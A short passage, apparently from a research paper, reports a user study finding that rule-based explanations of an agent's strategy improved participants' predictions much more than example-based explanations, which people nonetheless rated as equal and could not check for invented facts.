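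The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the rule-based explanations as with the example-based ones, and 4 times as high as with no explanation, which suggests that the example-based explanations made predictions worse than no explanation did. Yet participants showed no significant preference for the rule-based explanations. In interviews, some said they had noticed that the example-based explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better, because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also could not reliably detect invented facts.
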